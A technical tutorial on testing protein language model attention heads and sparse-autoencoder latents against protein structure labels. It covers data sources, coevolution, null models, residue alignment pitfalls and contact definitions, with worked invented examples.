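# Scoring protein model latents and attention heads against residue-level protein structure

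## What is scored, and against what

Protein language models are neural networks trained on the amino-acid sequences of proteins, roughly as text models are trained on sentences. Their training data doesn't include the proteins' three-dimensional shapes, but parts of the networks still correspond to features of those shapes. In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) found one component that placed about 45% of its strong connections on pairs of amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein, although only 1.3% of all pairs do. Researchers use such matches to infer what a network has learned from sequence alone. How strong this evidence is depends on how they labelled the structure and what they compared the score with.

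### Residues and the shape of a chain

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and nearly all natural proteins use the same 20 kinds. Macmillan's biochemistry textbook describes each amino acid as a central carbon atom bonded to an amino group, a carboxylic acid group, a hydrogen atom and a side chain that differs between kinds. Biologists call the central carbon Cα and the first carbon of the side chain Cβ. Glycine has no Cβ because its side chain is a single hydrogen atom. Each amino acid in a chain is called a residue, so valines at positions 3 and 7 are two separate residues. The atoms that link one residue to the next form the backbone, and the side chains stick out from it.

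Structural tests mostly use three properties of the folded chain. Local shape, or secondary structure, is the path of the backbone over a few neighbouring residues. The *Guide to Understanding PDB Data*, a primer from RCSB PDB, the American branch of the Protein Data Bank, describes two common forms. An alpha helix is a coil whose residues form hydrogen bonds with others further along the same coil. A beta strand is a stretched-out segment that bonds to the strands beside it. Burial is how much the rest of the protein shields a residue from the surrounding water. The interior of myoglobin, an oxygen-binding protein, consists almost entirely of nonpolar residues, according to Macmillan's *Tertiary Structure*. Spatial neighbours are residues that the fold brings close together, often from distant parts of the chain. Two residues are in contact if they are closer than a stated cutoff, often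 8 ångström (0.8 nanometres).

Each residue has one label for local shape and one for burial, while contact is labeled for each pair of residues. Many proteins have stretches that never settle into a fixed shape, where these labels mean little.

### Measured structures and computed ones

The Protein Data Bank (PDB), founded in 1971, is the public archive of experimentally determined structures. It reached 250,441 entries in March 2026, according to *2026 News* (2026) from wwPDB, the partnership that runs it. An entry lists atoms and their coordinates, along with details of the experiment. The same file usually includes bound molecules, ions and water, and may contain several copies of a protein. RCSB PDB's *Organization of 3D Structures in the Protein Data Bank* describes an entry for sickle-cell haemoglobin with two complexes of four protein chains each, so anyone who tests a language model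 on it has to choose a chain first. Other entries are missing parts of the chain because flexible loops don't show up clearly in the experimental data.

Scientists infer PDB coordinates from measurements. X-ray crystallography, the most common method, produces a map of electron density; NMR spectroscopy produces a list of atomic nuclei that are near one another; electron microscopy produces images. These data are rarely enough to place every atom, so scientists also use the known sequence and typical bond lengths and angles. RCSB PDB describes the result as "a balanced mixture of experimental observation and knowledge-based modeling".

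The AlphaFold Protein Structure Database (AlphaFold DB) contains over 200 million predicted protein structures. They come from AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind neural network trained on PDB structures, which computes coordinates from a protein's sequence and an alignment of related sequences. Each entry gives one predicted structure for one sequence, with AlphaFold's confidence in each residue and an estimated error for each pair of residues. Since the update that Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*, entries also include the alignment used for the prediction. The update also corrected some outdated entries. Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025) had reported in *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* that 631 of 20,504 full-length human structures conflicted with the current reference sequences. AlphaFold DB covers far more proteins than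 the PDB, but comparing a language model with an AlphaFold structure means comparing two networks that both learned from natural protein sequences.

### Why training on sequences could produce structural signal

ESM-2, a family of protein language models from Meta, is trained by hiding about 15% of the residues in a sequence and having the network predict the hidden amino acids from the rest (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026, *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*). The loss at a hidden position is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right amino acid.

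Nothing in that objective mentions shape, but evolution has left traces of shape in the sequences. Suppose residues 20 and 75 of some protein touch, one a positively charged lysine (K) and the other a negatively charged glutamate (E). A mutation from K to E at position 20 puts two negative charges side by side and loosens the fold. A second mutation, from E to K at position 75, repairs it. The protein's relatives then tend to have K–E or E–K at these positions, and seldom K–K or E–E. Biologists call such linked change coevolution. One measure of it, which *Inferring Pairwise Interactions from Biological Data Using Maximum-Entropy Probability Models* sets out, is the mutual information of positions i and j:

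MIᵢⱼ = Σ fᵢⱼ(a, b) · ln [ fᵢⱼ(a, b) / ( fᵢ(a) · fⱼ(b) ) ]

Here fᵢ(a) is the share of related sequences with amino acid a at position i, fᵢⱼ(a, b) is the share with a at i and b at j, and the sum runs over all combinations of a and b. If half the sequences have K at i and E at j, and the other half have E at i and K at j, the sum is ln 2, about 0.69. If the two positions varied independently, it would be zero.

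The mutual information also equals the average amount by which a fill-in-the-blank network can lower its loss at a hidden position 20 by using position 75. With no other information, a network that ignores position 75 can do no better than p = ½ at position 20, a loss of 0.69, while one that uses it can bring the loss to zero. Vig and colleagues gave a version of this explanation in words, suggesting that a model may acquire useful context for predicting a hidden residue by attending to that residue's contacts.

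Residues can vary together without being in contact. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also vary together, and related proteins share many mutations because they share ancestors. *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation* (Marks, Colwell and colleagues, 2011) addresses how to separate true couplings from these other correlations. The classical method is a Potts model, which fits the couplings between all pairs of positions in an alignment at once, so that direct couplings can account for indirect correlations.

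There is decent evidence that ESM-2 stores something similar. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) changed each residue in turn and recorded how the model's predictions shifted at every other position. The resulting couplings identified contacts with an average precision of 0.80 over 1,431 proteins, against 0.67 for a classical linear model. They also masked all of a sequence except two short segments that touch, then unmasked the residues flanking them. For segments more than 100 residues apart, flanks of 30 residues were enough to recover half of the contacts. Physics seems to play little part in these predictions. ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM-2, predicted almost the same shape for a myoglobin variant lacking two helices as for the matching part of the full protein, even though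 this left hydrophobic residues exposed. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ESM-2 looks up statistics for pairs of sequence motifs.

In *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (November 2026), Batra and Keluskar renamed the 20 amino-acid letters consistently across whole protein families. Every frequency in the alignment moves to a new letter and keeps its value, so the classical estimators return the same contacts. ESM-2 with 650 million parameters kept 1.5% of its own predicted contacts, averaged over nine proteins. When the swaps stayed within groups of chemically similar amino acids, it kept 65.5%. Batra and Keluskar also measured how unfamiliar the renamed sequences were to the model. This unfamiliarity levelled off while contacts kept disappearing, so it cannot be the whole cause. The loss of contacts fits the motif account well, since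 a model that recognises motifs by their letters would no longer recognise them after the renaming. It counts against the stronger sense of "coevolution", in which the network computes contacts from patterns of covariation regardless of the letters, as an alignment method does.

Coevolution also doesn't determine where in a network the signal ends up. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, found it concentrated in a small subset of attention heads in models that see the sequence on both sides of a residue, and absent in two models that read only from left to right.

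### Attention heads and latents

ESM-2 is a transformer, a stack of layers that each update one vector per residue. Within a layer, an attention head sets how much each position draws on every other. The head turns the vector of residue i into a query qᵢ and the vector of residue j into a key kⱼ, both of length d. The attention weight from i to j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

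The attention weights from any one position are positive and sum to 1. For a protein of length L, a head gives an L × L matrix of weights once the researcher removes the start and end markers that many models add to the sequence. This matrix need not be symmetric, but contact between residues is, so researchers commonly average αᵢⱼ and αⱼᵢ before scoring.

Latents come from a separate network, which researchers train on the vectors of a finished language model. Single entries of those vectors seldom have a clean meaning, apparently because the model packs many concepts into few dimensions. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Setlur and colleagues use the basic form. Let x be the vector of one residue, with m numbers, and f(x) the list of its F latent values, with F much larger than m:

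- Encoder: f(x) = ReLU(E x + b₁)
- Decoder: x̂ = D f(x) + b₂
- Training loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖f(x)‖₁

E and D are learned matrices, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction x̂. The term ‖f(x)‖₁ penalises the sum of the latent values, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Column r of D is the direction that latent r contributes to the reconstruction. For the smallest ESM-2, m is 320 and F is 10,240. Other versions drop the λ term and keep only the k largest latents at each residue. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) keeps 32 out of 16,384.

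For a protein of L residues, one latent gives a vector of L values, one per residue. The model's representation of each residue already includes information from the rest of the chain through attention, so the latent's value at one position can reflect residues far away.

### Label, unit, score and null model

Every test of a head or latent against structure involves four choices: the label, the unit that has the label (a residue or a pair of residues), the score, and the null model, a comparison that keeps some properties of the data but destroys the match being tested. An invented ten-residue protein is enough to show how these choices interact. It folds into a hairpin, two side-by-side strands joined by a tight turn.

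| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amino acid | K | T | V | I | N | G | V | I | T | E |
| In a strand | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Latent value | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

We first score the latent, with the residue as the unit and "in a strand" as the label. If we count the latent as active above 0.5, it is active at positions 3, 4, 7 and 8. All four are in strands, so precision, the share of active residues that have the label, is 1. Recall, the share of labelled residues that are active, is 4/6. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 0.8. This is only slightly better than the 0.75 that a latent active at every position would score, since six residues in ten have the label.

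One null model places the four active positions at random. Of the 210 possible placements, 15 fall entirely within strands, so one in 14 does as well as the real latent. Random placement also breaks up the two runs of neighbouring positions. A second null model keeps the runs by sliding the whole pattern along the chain and wrapping it round at the end. Two of its ten placements do as well, counting the real one.

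The head is scored on pairs of residues, with contact as the label. Pairs fewer than three positions apart are excluded because the chain itself keeps them close. In this example, four of the 28 remaining pairs are contacts (1–10, 2–9, 3–8 and 4–7). If the head's five highest averaged weights fall on 3–8, 4–7, 2–9, 5–9 and 2–6, three of the five are contacts, a precision of 0.6. Five pairs drawn at random would do at least as well about 1% of the time, so the head's 0.6 is better evidence of a match than the latent's perfect precision.

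Published tests make these choices differently. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) scored latents of ESM-2 against annotations from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. Setlur and colleagues instead trained a classifier that uses the geometry of the backbone near a residue to predict whether a latent is active there.

| Study | Label | Unit | Score | Null model or baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
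| Vig and colleagues | Contact within 8 ångström, at least 6 positions apart | Pair | Share of attention weights above 0.3 that fall on contacts | Background frequency of contacts; shuffled attention weights |
| Simon and Zou | Swiss-Prot annotation | Residue, with recall counted per annotated domain | F1 at the best of five activation thresholds | The same analysis on an ESM-2 with shuffled parameters |
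| Setlur and colleagues | 44 measures, mostly geometric, of a 21-residue window | Residue | Area under the precision–recall curve | Active positions shuffled within each protein, 100 times |

The comparisons in the last column test different things. Shuffling a network's parameters removes what it learned, which tests whether training matters. Shuffling a latent's active positions tests whether it is active in the right places, without changing the network.

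A high score shows an association, but not that the model uses the structure. Vig and colleagues call their own analyses "purely associative". The invented latent is active on exactly the valines (V) and isoleucines (I), which are both common in strands, so a latent that detects only those two amino acids would earn the same F1 of 0.8. Real latents of this sort are common. In the ESM-2 with shuffled parameters, Simon and Zou found hundreds of latents tied to single amino-acid types and none that matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Even a latent that does follow strands might have no effect on the model's output, if later layers do not use it. Researchers can test for an effect by changing the latent's value and checking whether the predictions change. Simon and Zou did this for latents active on every third residue of collagen-like sequences, where glycine recurs. Raising the latents' values at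 one glycine made the model more likely to predict glycine at a hidden position three places along. This is evidence that the model uses a repeat in the sequence, but it does not show whether the model uses a fold.

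## Choosing structures and aligning them with the model's input

A language model's vectors and attention weights are indexed by position in its input sequence. The structural labels come from a file of atomic coordinates, which may lack some of the residues in that sequence, include others that the natural protein doesn't have, and number them differently. Most of the work before scoring is making sure that label i and the model's position i refer to the same residue.

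### Selecting entries

Researchers usually filter crystal structures on two measures of quality. Resolution, in ångström, is the size of the finest detail the data can separate, so lower is better. The R-value is the mismatch between the measured diffraction data and the data the finished structural model would produce. A typical filter, described in *Evaluation of residue-residue contact prediction methods*, requires a resolution better than 2.0 ångström, an R-value of at most 0.3 and at least 50 residues. *ProteinNet* (AlQuraishi, 2019) ranked structures of similar proteins by 1/resolution − R-value. A structure at 2.0 ångström with an R-value of 0.20 scores 0.30, while one at 2.5 ångström with an R-value of 0.22 scores 0.18. NMR structures have no resolution in this sense, so a resolution filter removes them without warning.

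Some low-resolution entries give only the Cα atom of each residue. RCSB PDB uses a potassium channel, entry 1f6g, as an example. These entries are enough to find contacts between Cα atoms, but not to find secondary structure, which the standard program DSSP assigns from backbone hydrogen bonds.

Requiring complete chains is impractical, because about 90% of the experimental models in the PDB lack some residues that were in the sample, according to Proteopedia's *Missing residues and incomplete sidechains*. AlQuraishi dropped an entry only if more than 90% of its residues were unresolved, and recorded the gaps in the rest. A test of a few hundred proteins can use a stricter limit with little loss.

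From 21 July 2027, new PDB entries will have 12-character identifiers and come only in PDBx/mmCIF format, according to RCSB PDB's *Structures Without Legacy PDB Format Files*. Scripts that read only the legacy PDB format will miss them.

### One chain, or the whole assembly

The coordinates of a crystal entry usually cover the asymmetric unit, the smallest piece from which symmetry operations rebuild the crystal. This may differ from the biological assembly, the complex that works in the cell. Haemoglobin works as four chains, but entry 1hho has two, and some other haemoglobin entries have eight or more. The archive offers the assembly as a separate file.

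The choice does not affect contacts within one chain, because the chain has the same shape in both files. But it can affect burial, because a residue where two chains meet is exposed when the chain stands alone and buried in the assembly. The data files for NetSurfP, which predicts secondary structure and accessibility, therefore hold separate values for the isolated chain and the complex, according to DTU Health Tech's format description.

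The assembly also explains some apparent errors. *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners* (Rao, Meier and colleagues, 2020) describes a protein for which ESM-1b, a predecessor of ESM-2, predicted contacts far from any contact within the chain. The protein binds a copy of itself, and the predicted contacts were between the two copies. The model receives the sequence once, so a weight from i to j doesn't show whether a contact is within a copy or between copies. A reasonable approach is to label the most complete chain, use the assembly to find residue pairs that touch only across copies, and score those pairs separately.

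### Clustering by sequence identity

*Unified access to up-to-date residue-level annotations from UniProtKB and other biological databases* (Choudhary, Anyango and colleagues, 2023) reports that in March 2023 the PDB held over 200,000 entries for only about 61,000 different proteins. A random sample of entries would therefore include much-studied proteins many times. An attention head that matched the structures of one large protein family would then appear to match protein structure in general, and the sample would provide far fewer independent tests than it has entries.

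The usual remedy is to cluster the sequences and keep one member of each cluster. Clustering needs thresholds for sequence identity (the share of aligned residues that are the same in both proteins) and coverage (the share of a protein's length that the alignment spans). Setlur and colleagues clustered Swiss-Prot with the program MMseqs2 at 30% identity and 80% coverage in both directions, then drew 50,000 sequences with at most one from each cluster. Both proteins must meet the coverage threshold, so a 100-residue protein that perfectly matches part of a 400-residue one stays in a separate cluster, because the alignment covers only a quarter of the longer protein.

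A coverage requirement is fine for a varied sample, but risky when a researcher picks a head or an activation threshold on one set of proteins and tests it on another, because the same domain can be in both. AlQuraishi required 80% coverage when thinning the training data but dropped the requirement when separating validation proteins from it. A set clustered at 30% identity can still contain distant relatives with the same fold. Comparing single sequences no longer finds relatives reliably below about 20% identity, so AlQuraishi compared whole alignments of related sequences instead and could separate proteins down to 10%.

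The choice of representative matters too, because two proteins near the edges of neighbouring clusters can be more similar than the threshold allows. AlQuraishi therefore started from the protein at the centre of each cluster and chose the best structure among its relatives at 95% sequence identity. None of this removes pretraining overlap, since a protein can be the only member of its cluster and still be in the language model's training data.

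### Three numbering schemes and the SIFTS mapping

A residue in a PDB entry can have three different numbers. The third refers to UniProt, the protein sequence database that includes Swiss-Prot.

| Scheme | How it counts | Main trap |
|---|---|---|
| Deposited sequence (`label_seq_id`) | From 1 at the first residue of the sample, rising by one | Includes residues that experimenters added |
| Author (`auth_seq_id`) | However the depositor chose | Can skip numbers or use one number for several residues |
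| UniProt | From 1 at the start of the reference sequence | Gives added residues no number, and varies with the isoform |

The deposited sequence is the most complete record of the sample, because wwPDB (2025) requires it to include every residue present in the experiment, even those without coordinates. Its numbering can differ from the author's, as in one wwPDB sample file where the same glutamate is number 75 in the deposited sequence and 167 in the author's numbering. A difference of one is harder to spot. In entry 1cbs, for example, the author's aspartate 116 is residue 117 in UniProt.

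Authors sometimes number residues to match a related protein. If their protein has two extra residues after number 52, they may label these 52A and 52B. The letter is an insertion code, and a script that reads only the number will put three residues at position 52.

SIFTS, which UniProt and the European branch of the PDB began in 2002, connects the schemes by listing the matching UniProt position for each residue of a PDB chain. It is updated weekly. According to Choudhary and colleagues, curators first assign a UniProt entry to each chain. Software then aligns the chain with that entry's sequence and its isoforms (variant forms of the same protein) and marks the match with the highest identity as the best mapping. Updated PDBx/mmCIF files include the resulting number beside each atom. The best match can be an isoform other than the standard sequence, so anyone who combines these numbers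 with a sequence from elsewhere should check that both refer to the same isoform.

The mapping is usually right, but not always. Bellaiche, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *PDBe‐SIFTS*, compared the automatic choice of UniProt entry with about 380,000 curated mappings, and the two agreed in 93.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements involved ambiguous cases, such as near-identical proteins from different species or artificial fusions of two proteins. Errors can also occur within an alignment. In entry 2xde, a stretch of ten residues is absent from the chain, and the older procedure matched a single glycine to the middle of the gap. The new version checks whether neighbouring residues are bonded, with the carbon of one within 1.42 ångström of the nitrogen of the next, and moves misplaced residues back to their neighbours. About 2% of chains had this problem.

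### Building the label vector

The researcher must decide which sequence to give the model. The deposited sequence matches the coordinates most closely, but around 58% of PDB structures contain only a fragment of the protein, so the model would lack context from the rest. The UniProt sequence restores that context and leaves out artificial additions, but using it depends on the mapping between UniProt and PDB residues. Either sequence works if the label positions refer to the same one.

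The safest procedure starts from that sequence rather than from the atoms:

1. Make a vector with one entry per letter of the input, and set every entry to "unknown".
2. Compute the label of each residue that has coordinates.
3. Look up that residue's position in the input and write the label there.
4. Leave out of the score every position that is still unknown.

For residue pairs, an L × L matrix replaces the vector, and a pair stays unknown if either residue is unknown. This procedure handles most of the oddities in PDB files, as long as the script never finds a position by counting rows.

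Expression tags are short sequences that experimenters attach to the ends of a protein, often to purify it. They have no UniProt number, so they drop out when the input is the UniProt sequence. If the input is the deposited sequence, the tags can stay in it, but the score should exclude them. Engineered mutations change amino acids without shifting positions. An entry with the mutation Y20K has a lysine where UniProt has a tyrosine, so the label at position 20 describes the lysine. This rarely matters for contacts between backbone positions, but it does for a latent that tracks amino-acid types, and the simplest fix is to mask the position.

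Chemically modified residues can also cause misalignment. Crystallographers often replace methionine with selenomethionine, which PDB files list under its own code, MSE. A script that accepts only the 20 standard residues will delete it and shift every later residue by one position. Reading MSE as methionine prevents this. Other modifications change how many residues the file lists. In entry 1yjf, three neighbouring residues (65 to 67) have reacted to form a single light-absorbing group, which the file lists as one unit with three parent residues. In entry 5ZA2, position 58 appears twice because some copies of the protein have a serine there and others have a phosphorylated serine.

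Atoms can also have two sets of coordinates, each with an occupancy, the share of molecules in that position. The glutamate in wwPDB's sample file has occupancies of 0.58 and 0.42, and its two Cα positions are only 0.1 ångström apart. Taking the set with the higher occupancy is usually enough, though a contact or an accessibility value can depend on which of two positions a side chain is in. An occupancy of zero means the depositor included atoms the data do not support, and the residue should count as missing.

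Long proteins may exceed the model's input limit. Rao, Meier and colleagues removed 43 of 15,051 proteins because they exceeded the 1,024 positions on which ESM-1b was trained. Vig and colleagues truncated sequences at 512 residues, which shortened about 6% of them. Truncation keeps more proteins, but the labels need to be truncated at the same residue as the input, so the test loses every contact that involves a later residue.

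### Why missing residues need a mask

A residue without coordinates has an unknown label, not a negative one. Suppose a head's ten highest-scoring pairs are six contacts, two non-contacts and two pairs that involve an unresolved residue. Precision is 0.6 if the unresolved pairs count as errors and 0.75 (6/8) if they are excluded. Masking the unresolved pairs before ranking moves the next two pairs with known labels into the top ten.

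Deleting the missing residues from the sequence is worse. Take a protein of 150 residues in which 60 to 66 are unresolved, and suppose that a script reads the sequence from the coordinates. The resulting string has 143 letters, with residue 59 directly before residue 67:

| | Residues 59 and 67 | Residues 50 and 74 |
|---|---|---|
| True separation | 8 | 24 |
| Separation in the shortened string | 1 | 17 |
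| Effect | Removed by a filter that requires at least 6 | No longer counts as long-range (24 or more) |

The separation is too small by seven for all 4,956 pairs that span the gap, so the long-range test wrongly excludes 140 of them. The model's input is also wrong, because it joins two residues that were never neighbours and shifts the position of every residue after them.

The score may not reveal this. Rao, Meier and colleagues inserted runs of alanine into 1,000 sequences, and ESM-1b's contact predictions stayed accurate until the insertion in the middle exceeded about 64 residues. If the model tolerates deletions as well, a missing loop of seven residues would hardly change the predicted contacts, but the separation filter would still discard true contacts.

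Masking also has a drawback, because the flexible regions missing from a structure are often at the active site or binding site, as RCSB PDB notes. A masked score applies only to the ordered part of the protein. A latent that is active mainly in flexible loops may have almost no labelled residues left, and a low score would then mean very little.

### When structures of one protein disagree

Experimenters often solve the structure of the same protein several times, with different binding partners or under different conditions. Two loops of SIV protease, an enzyme from a relative of HIV, are too mobile to appear in entry 1az5, so the labels of their residues are unknown. In entry 1yti, a bound inhibitor holds the loops in a stable shape, and the same residues have ordinary labels.

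Labels can also conflict between structures. Suppose two residues are 7.6, 7.8, 7.9 and 8.3 ångström apart in four structures and unresolved in a fifth. With a cutoff of 8 ångström, a researcher who uses only one structure gets "contact", "no contact" or "unknown", depending on which structure they choose. A majority vote among the four known labels gives "contact", and the contact frequency among them is 0.75.

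Using one structure is simple, and all its labels come from a shape that the protein really had. A majority vote across structures can produce a contact map that matches none of them. If three structures have the contacts {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, the majority map contains all three contacts, but each structure has only two. Contact frequencies preserve the disagreement between structures, but they depend on what experimenters chose to study, so forty entries with similar inhibitors would outweigh two without any.

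For most tests, it is best to take the main labels from one good structure per protein and use the protein's other structures as a check. One check is to rescore the head or latent on only the residues or pairs whose label is the same in every structure. Another is to score one structure's labels against another's, which shows how much of the shortfall from a perfect score could come from the labels themselves.

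### Ready-made sets

Several public datasets settle many of these choices in advance.

| Set | What it fixes | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| ProteinNet | Release dates, masks for missing residues, versions thinned at 30% to 100% identity | Treats each chain separately; keeps only the first model of an entry |
| TAPE contacts | 25,299 training, 224 validation and 40 test proteins; 30% identity; contact below 8 ångström | Very small test set |
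| TAPE secondary structure | 8,678 training and 2,170 validation proteins; 25% identity; three test sets | Different proteins from the contact set |
| trRosetta | 15,051 crystal chains from before May 2018; under 30% identity; at least 100 related sequences each | Favours well-populated families |
| CAMEO targets | Release dates | Often familiar folds |

ProteinNet follows CASP, a contest held every two years to predict protein structures that are not yet public. Each of its six versions contains only data available before a particular contest began. Some of its secondary-structure labels are missing, and *AttSec* reports that about 38,000 of 39,120 training sequences were usable. *Evaluating Protein Transfer Learning with TAPE* (Rao, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) takes its contact set from ProteinNet and its secondary-structure set from the NetSurfP-2.0 data. Vig and colleagues used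 both sets, so their results for contacts and secondary structure come from different samples of proteins.

The trRosetta set, made for the structure predictor of that name, is still in use. *Generating Dynamic Structures Through Physics‐Based Sampling of Predicted Inter‐Residue Geometries* (2026) kept 14,275 of its chains after removing relatives of the test proteins. The set's requirement of 100 related sequences made sense for a predictor that takes alignments as input, but it biases a test of language models. Rao, Meier and colleagues found that ESM-1b's contact precision tends to rise with the number of related sequences, so an average over this set probably overstates how well an attention head would do on proteins with few relatives.

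CAMEO runs the same kind of contest continuously. Its targets are dated, so a researcher can pick structures that became public after some cutoff. For example, *Improved Protein Structure Prediction Using a New Multi‐Scale Network and Homologous Templates* uses 161 targets from June to September 2020. A new structure can still belong to a protein whose sequence has been public for years.

### Finding an off-by-one error

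An alignment that is off by one position seldom makes a program fail, and the scores can look plausible. In the ten-residue hairpin of the previous section, the latent had an F1 of 0.8 for strands. Moving every strand label one place to the right lowers this only to 0.6, because most residues in a strand have neighbours with the same label. The head's precision falls from 0.6 to zero, because none of its five pairs matches a shifted contact. A shift lowers precision less on real contact maps, where contacts tend to lie next to one another.

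The first check is whether the amino acid in the coordinates matches the letter in the input at every labelled position, apart from known mutations and modified residues. If the two sequences are offset by one position, agreement in a typical protein falls to about 6%. The comparison should run separately on each stretch between gaps, because an error often begins at a gap and leaves the positions before it correctly aligned.

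The Cα atoms of bonded neighbours are normally about 3.8 ångström apart, so a much larger distance between positions i and i + 1 means that residues are missing between them.

Neither check covers the model's output. If a script doesn't remove the start marker, it pairs each label with the vector from one position earlier, and cutting the output to the right length hides the mistake. The model's predictions reveal it, because when no residues are masked, the most probable letter at each position should nearly always be the input letter.

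A final check is to repeat the whole test with the labels shifted by −3 to +3 positions. For a head that follows contacts, the average score over many proteins should peak at a shift of zero, and a peak at +1 or −1 almost certainly means an indexing error. A latent can be active just before or after the feature it follows, so a shifted peak for a latent counts as an error only if the amino-acid letters also disagree.

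## Defining a contact: atoms, distance cutoffs and sequence separation

A contact map uses the aligned coordinates to assign one label to each pair of residues. To build it, a researcher chooses an atom to represent each residue, a distance cutoff and a minimum separation along the chain. Published tests of language models differ in all three choices, so the same attention head can score quite differently on the same proteins.

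### From coordinates to a map

1. Take the coordinates of one atom from each residue and store them at the residue's position in the model's input.
2. For every pair, compute the distance dᵢⱼ = √((xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² + (zᵢ − zⱼ)²).
3. Set Cᵢⱼ to 1 if dᵢⱼ is below the cutoff and to 0 otherwise. A pair with an unresolved residue stays unknown.
4. Drop the pairs that are too close along the chain, and count each remaining pair once, since Cᵢⱼ = Cⱼᵢ.

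Suppose the chosen atom has coordinates, in ångström, of (12, 4, 7) in residue 20 and (15, 8, 12) in residue 75. The coordinates differ by 3, 4 and 5, so the distance is √50, or about 7.1 ångström. The pair is a contact at a cutoff of 8 ångström but not at 6.5. Papers differ on whether a pair exactly at the cutoff counts, but this almost never matters because PDB coordinates have three decimal places.

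### Choosing the atom

Every amino acid has a Cα, so distances between Cα atoms are the easiest to compute. They show how close two stretches of backbone are, but not whether the side chains face each other. The Cβ gives a rough idea of where the side chain points. It sits about 1.5 ångström from the Cα, so the Cα–Cα and Cβ–Cβ distances of a residue pair can differ by up to about 3 ångström. Glycine has no Cβ, so its Cα is usually used instead. If the file lacks the Cβ of any other residue, the safest label for that residue's pairs is "unknown".

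Another option is the shortest distance between any non-hydrogen ("heavy") atom of one residue and any heavy atom of the other, usually with a cutoff of 4 to 5 ångström. This is the closest of the three to physical touching. Some invented pairs show how the definitions disagree (distances in ångström):

| Pair | Cα distance | Cβ distance | Closest heavy atoms | Contact under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
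| Side chains face each other | 9.0 | 6.2 | 3.8 | Cβ below 8; heavy atoms below 5 |
| Side chains point apart | 6.5 | 9.3 | 5.4 | Cα below 8 |
| Long side chains meet at their tips | 13.5 | 11.2 | 2.9 | Heavy atoms below 5 |

*Investigations of optimal residue contact definitions for template-based protein structure prediction* reports that Cα distances capture contacts between neighbouring strands in β sheets better than Cβ distances, because the side chains of interacting residues sometimes point in opposite directions.

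The last row could describe the coevolving lysine and glutamate from the first section, with both side chains extended. Their Cβ atoms are too far apart to count as a contact, so a head that had learned this coupling would lose precision under the Cβ definition even though the interaction is real. The heavy-atom definition counts the pair, but it needs complete side chains, and its labels can change when a side chain rotates while the backbone stays still.

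### The 8 ångström convention

Two residues are usually defined as being in contact if their Cβ atoms (Cα for glycine) are less than 8 ångström apart. This definition comes from CASP, a contest in which participants were asked to list pairs of residues with a probability of contact for each. Assessors used the definition to check the lists against experimental structures. Developers of contact predictors then adopted it so that their results would be comparable. *RRCRank*, which combines several predictors, and *SPOT-Contact-LM*, which uses a language model, both cite CASP for their definition.

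There is no physical reason to prefer exactly 8 ångström. *Effective inter-residue contact definitions for accurate protein fold recognition* compared definitions by how well they help recognise proteins with the same fold, and found a Cβ cutoff of 6.5 ångström among the best. *Investigations of optimal residue contact definitions* found that the best choice depends on the fold, and that a larger cutoff often helps capture the arrangement of helices and strands that don't physically touch. Recognising folds is a different task from scoring attention heads, so these results don't justify abandoning the convention, but they do suggest repeating a test at a second cutoff. *ConEVA*, a toolbox for assessing predicted contacts, lets users switch between Cα and Cβ and set the sequence separation range.

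### The separation filter

Residues close along the chain are often close in space whatever the overall fold. In an ideal α-helix, each residue is 1.5 ångström further along the axis than the last and turned by 100°, and the Cα atoms are about 2.3 ångström from the axis. The distance between Cα atoms k positions apart is therefore

d(k) = √( (2 · 2.3 · sin(50° · k))² + (1.5 · k)² )

| Positions apart | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
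|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cα distance (ångström) | 5.1 | 6.2 | 8.7 | 9.8 | 10.5 | 12.4 |

At a cutoff of 8 ångström, residues in any helix are in contact up to four positions apart and no further. Cβ atoms are further from the helix axis than Cα atoms, at about 3.3 ångström, but they give the same result because they are 6.4 ångström apart at four positions and 9.7 at five. A β strand is more stretched out, at roughly 3.3 ångström per residue, so residues within it are in contact only up to two positions apart. A minimum sequence separation of 6 removes all these contacts. Without it, a head that always attended four positions back would score well on any helical protein.

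The filter also removes some contacts that do depend on the fold. In the ten-residue hairpin of the first section, pairs 3–8 and 4–7 join two different strands but are only five and three positions apart. A minimum separation of 6 keeps only pairs 1–10 and 2–9.

The minimum sequence separation needs to suit the distance cutoff. With a cutoff of 10 ångströms, residues six positions apart in a helix count as a contact, so a minimum separation of 6 no longer excludes all the contacts that occur in every helix.

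CASP divides the remaining pairs into short-range (6 to 11 positions apart), medium-range (12 to 23) and long-range (24 or more). Long-range contacts are the most informative about the overall fold. In *Effective inter-residue contact definitions*, contacts more than 23 positions apart distinguished folds with an area under the ROC curve of 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Contacts 11 to 23 apart reached 0.754, and those 5 to 10 apart reached 0.707.

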